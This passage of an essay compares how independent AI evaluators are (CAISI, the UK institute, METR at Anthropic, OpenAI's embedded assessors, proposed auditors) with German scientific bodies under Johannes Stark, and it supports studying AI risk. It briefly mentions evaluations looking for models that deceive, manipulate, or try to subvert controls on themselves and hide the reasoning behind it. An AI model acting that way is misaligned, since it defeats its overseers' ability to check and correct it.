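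When Rudolf Mentzel replaced Stark, six members, including the universities of Freiburg and Münster, contested the appointment. Officials satisfied the unanimity rule by pressuring these members until they gave in, and by January 1937 the court had a full set of consents.

### The elected bodies that refused Stark

Max von Laue had no legal power to stop Stark at Würzburg in 1933, but after Laue's speech about Galileo, the DPG chose Karl Mey, the head of research at the lamp manufacturer Osram, as president instead of Stark. Hoffmann and Walker write that Stark could retaliate only by forbidding the PTR's staff to serve as DPG officials. He could punish only his own employees, so he had no such power over Mey, who was paid by Osram.

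Laue also blocked Stark's election to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, although a Nobel laureate who headed the PTR could normally expect to become a member. In June 1940 younger Nazi members of the DPG tried to make Abraham Esau its president. Esau was a respected technical physicist with great influence in the government. The acting chairman, Jonathan Zenneck, did not mention politics but objected that Esau had too many other duties, and he proposed Carl Ramsauer. The executive committee agreed, with one vote against.

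The Prussian Academy and the DPG protected their own leadership much better than their members. In 1933 the academy's leaders felt obliged to say publicly that they were glad Einstein had gone, and in 1938 both bodies pushed out their last Jewish members. The regime may have tolerated their rejection of Stark because neither body mattered much to its science policy. AI evaluators cannot count on such neglect, because governments now care a great deal about what evaluators find.

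### Writing CAISSI's duties into law

No statute sets out what CAISI must do, so an administration can change its duties or close it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026, would remove that power. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the unit the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice its 2026 appropriation. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money.

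Transformer argues that the law would give the unit some insulation from politics and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The law would be less useful against the pressure CAISI faced in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns and halted the unit's reports without abolishing anything, and the unit could fulfil a legal duty to test while keeping its tests secret. To prevent another halt, Congress would have to require the unit to publish at least its main findings, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Somebody would also need the right to sue if no report appeared.

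Protecting the director from dismissal may be harder still. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, citing *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Judges might therefore also strike down a law that protected CAISSI's director. But American courts are far more willing to rule against the government than the court that registered Stark, as Judge Lin's decision in the Anthropic case showed. A clear statute would therefore offer more protection in Washington today than the Notgemeinschaft's statutes did in Berlin.

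Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, have also drafted a much broader law, the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release on 4 June. Transformer reported in July that the two sponsors had not formally introduced it and that the suspension of state laws left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Any bill, including the narrower one, will lapse if it has not become law when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

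Under the draft, the unit would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private auditors. A developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The requirement would stop companies from refusing outside scrutiny, and officials who silenced the government's own testers would still have to deal with the private auditors. But because those auditors would need a licence from the Commerce Department, they would have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

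### Evaluators in other countries

American officials cannot dismiss the UK AI Security Institute's staff or cut its budget. The institute has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing, so British evaluators may reach the same finding as their American colleagues and be free to publish it when the Americans are not. Foreign physicists protected relativity in much the same way in the 1930s.

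However, the British institute depends on its own ministers, and it could not compel American companies to give it access if the White House asked them to refuse.

National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shared methods make it harder to rig a standard. If the members agree before a test that a refusal containing a useful hint counts as help, an institute that later scores such answers as refusals will have to explain the change to the other members. The network offers little protection against a government that withholds a report, because each institute answers to its own government.

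### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes to prevent this with a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, assign them to companies, and pay for the audits from voluntary company fees.

Suppose there are ten accredited auditors, two of them lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one every time. If the clearinghouse instead picks the auditor at random for each audit, the chance of a lenient one is 20 per cent, and the chance of three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

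If the head of the clearinghouse assigns the auditors, that person can send a lenient auditor to a favoured company and the strictest to a company that has quarrelled with the president. The Notgemeinschaft was also an intermediary between funders and experts, and Stark could control so much research money because it passed through one office. A clearinghouse would therefore need to assign auditors by a method its head could not override, such as a public lottery. The voluntary fee is another weakness, because a company that disliked its auditors could stop paying.

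### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it.

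*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of six METR researchers' access to Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

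METR's published reviews show why a company's right to remove information from a review matters as much as its right to veto one. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked an entire review of its case that the risk from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

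For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader power than removing only the categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which important evidence was missing. Anthropic's greater use of its powers does not mean it had become more hostile to criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's risk report, while the later team had seen far more that a competitor would want, so Anthropic had more to remove.

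On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A wholly captive evaluator would probably have left that finding out. The disagreement was mild, though, and does not show what would happen if METR called a model too dangerous to release.

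OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

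The assignments are short and specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

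Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI kept it away from some part of training, Apollo could at least tell readers that its report did not cover that part. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot, warned that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

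### Auditors under the White House accord

The government's own answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start before those standards are set.

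If the auditors publish their findings, the public will depend less on CAISSI and on the companies' own claims. But the accord is voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor. A company that wants good relations with the White House might choose an auditor that officials like. The auditor would then have both commercial and political reasons to avoid an unwelcome finding.

### The objection that evaluators depend on the companies

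Critics argue that private evaluators merely exchange dependence on politicians for dependence on companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. METR also has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

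Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, but METR still has access only because the company chooses to grant it. METR's funding is more secure than its access. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and takes no cash from AI companies for its work. Gyges objects that METR accepts valuable free use of their models, and that $10 million of its funding came through a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

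The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve testing organizations, has tried to address such conflicts in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in it. Evaluators are asked whether they "simultaneously work" for the company they assess or for a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

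Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR seems to have told its readers about this, since Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report. But AEF-1 requires less disclosure than a careful evaluator may provide, so a careless one can comply while telling readers less.

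AEF-1 also bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not exclude Goodfire because of it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A tie to a competitor would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that evaluators will be too lenient. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

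Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already given a general answer to worries about evaluators' independence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could check the evaluators' judgement, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Publishing evidence is a better safeguard than listing past employers, because readers can test a conclusion without knowing anyone's motives.

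Readers can check an evaluator's judgement only if the evidence is published. Cotra accepted that companies would have to remove some commercial secrets. Six weeks later, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence about the acceleration of its own research, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. The evaluators' social ties and job prospects then matter again, and Bak-Coleman's stricter disclosure rules would be useful.

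### Who can stop an evaluation

| Evaluator | Who can dismiss staff | Who can cut funding | Who can deny access | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI today | The administration | Congress and the administration | AI companies | The administration |
| CAISSI under the June bill | Probably still the administration | Congress | AI companies | The administration, unless the law requires publication |
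| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The British government | AI companies | The British government |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Its donors | Anthropic | Nobody entirely, but Anthropic can remove evidence |
| OpenAI's assessors | Their own organizations | Their own funders | OpenAI | OpenAI can remove evidence and ask for delays |
| Clearinghouse auditors | Their own firms | Companies that stop paying fees | Companies that opt out | Depends on the founding law |
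| Accord auditors | Their own firms | The company that hires them | The same company | Depends on the contract |

Private evaluators are the safest from dismissals like those that did so much damage in Germany. Mey and Ramsauer had similar protection because they worked in industry, but Mey still praised Hitler in his speeches and Ramsauer offered physics to the armed forces. Privately employed evaluators may therefore still accommodate political pressure.

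If a government threatened a developer's contracts unless the developer ended an evaluator's access, the evaluator's staff would keep their jobs but have nothing to test. Companies can deny access to any evaluator in the table, and only compulsory audits like those in the Great American AI Act would change that.

Several evaluators are safer than one only if the same person cannot stop them all. Suppose that CAISSI and METR both find a serious flaw, that officials would suppress CAISSI's report half the time, and that the developer would remove the finding from METR's report half the time. If these decisions are independent, the public misses the flaw in 25 per cent of cases. If the developer also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to let either of them test the model, the public misses the flaw in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 per cent of cases.

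It is much easier to give evaluators the right to tell readers that something is missing than to give them legal independence or guaranteed access. METR used this right in November to report that Anthropic had removed evidence. CAISI's staff apparently had no such right in June, and the public learned from a newspaper that their reports had been halted.
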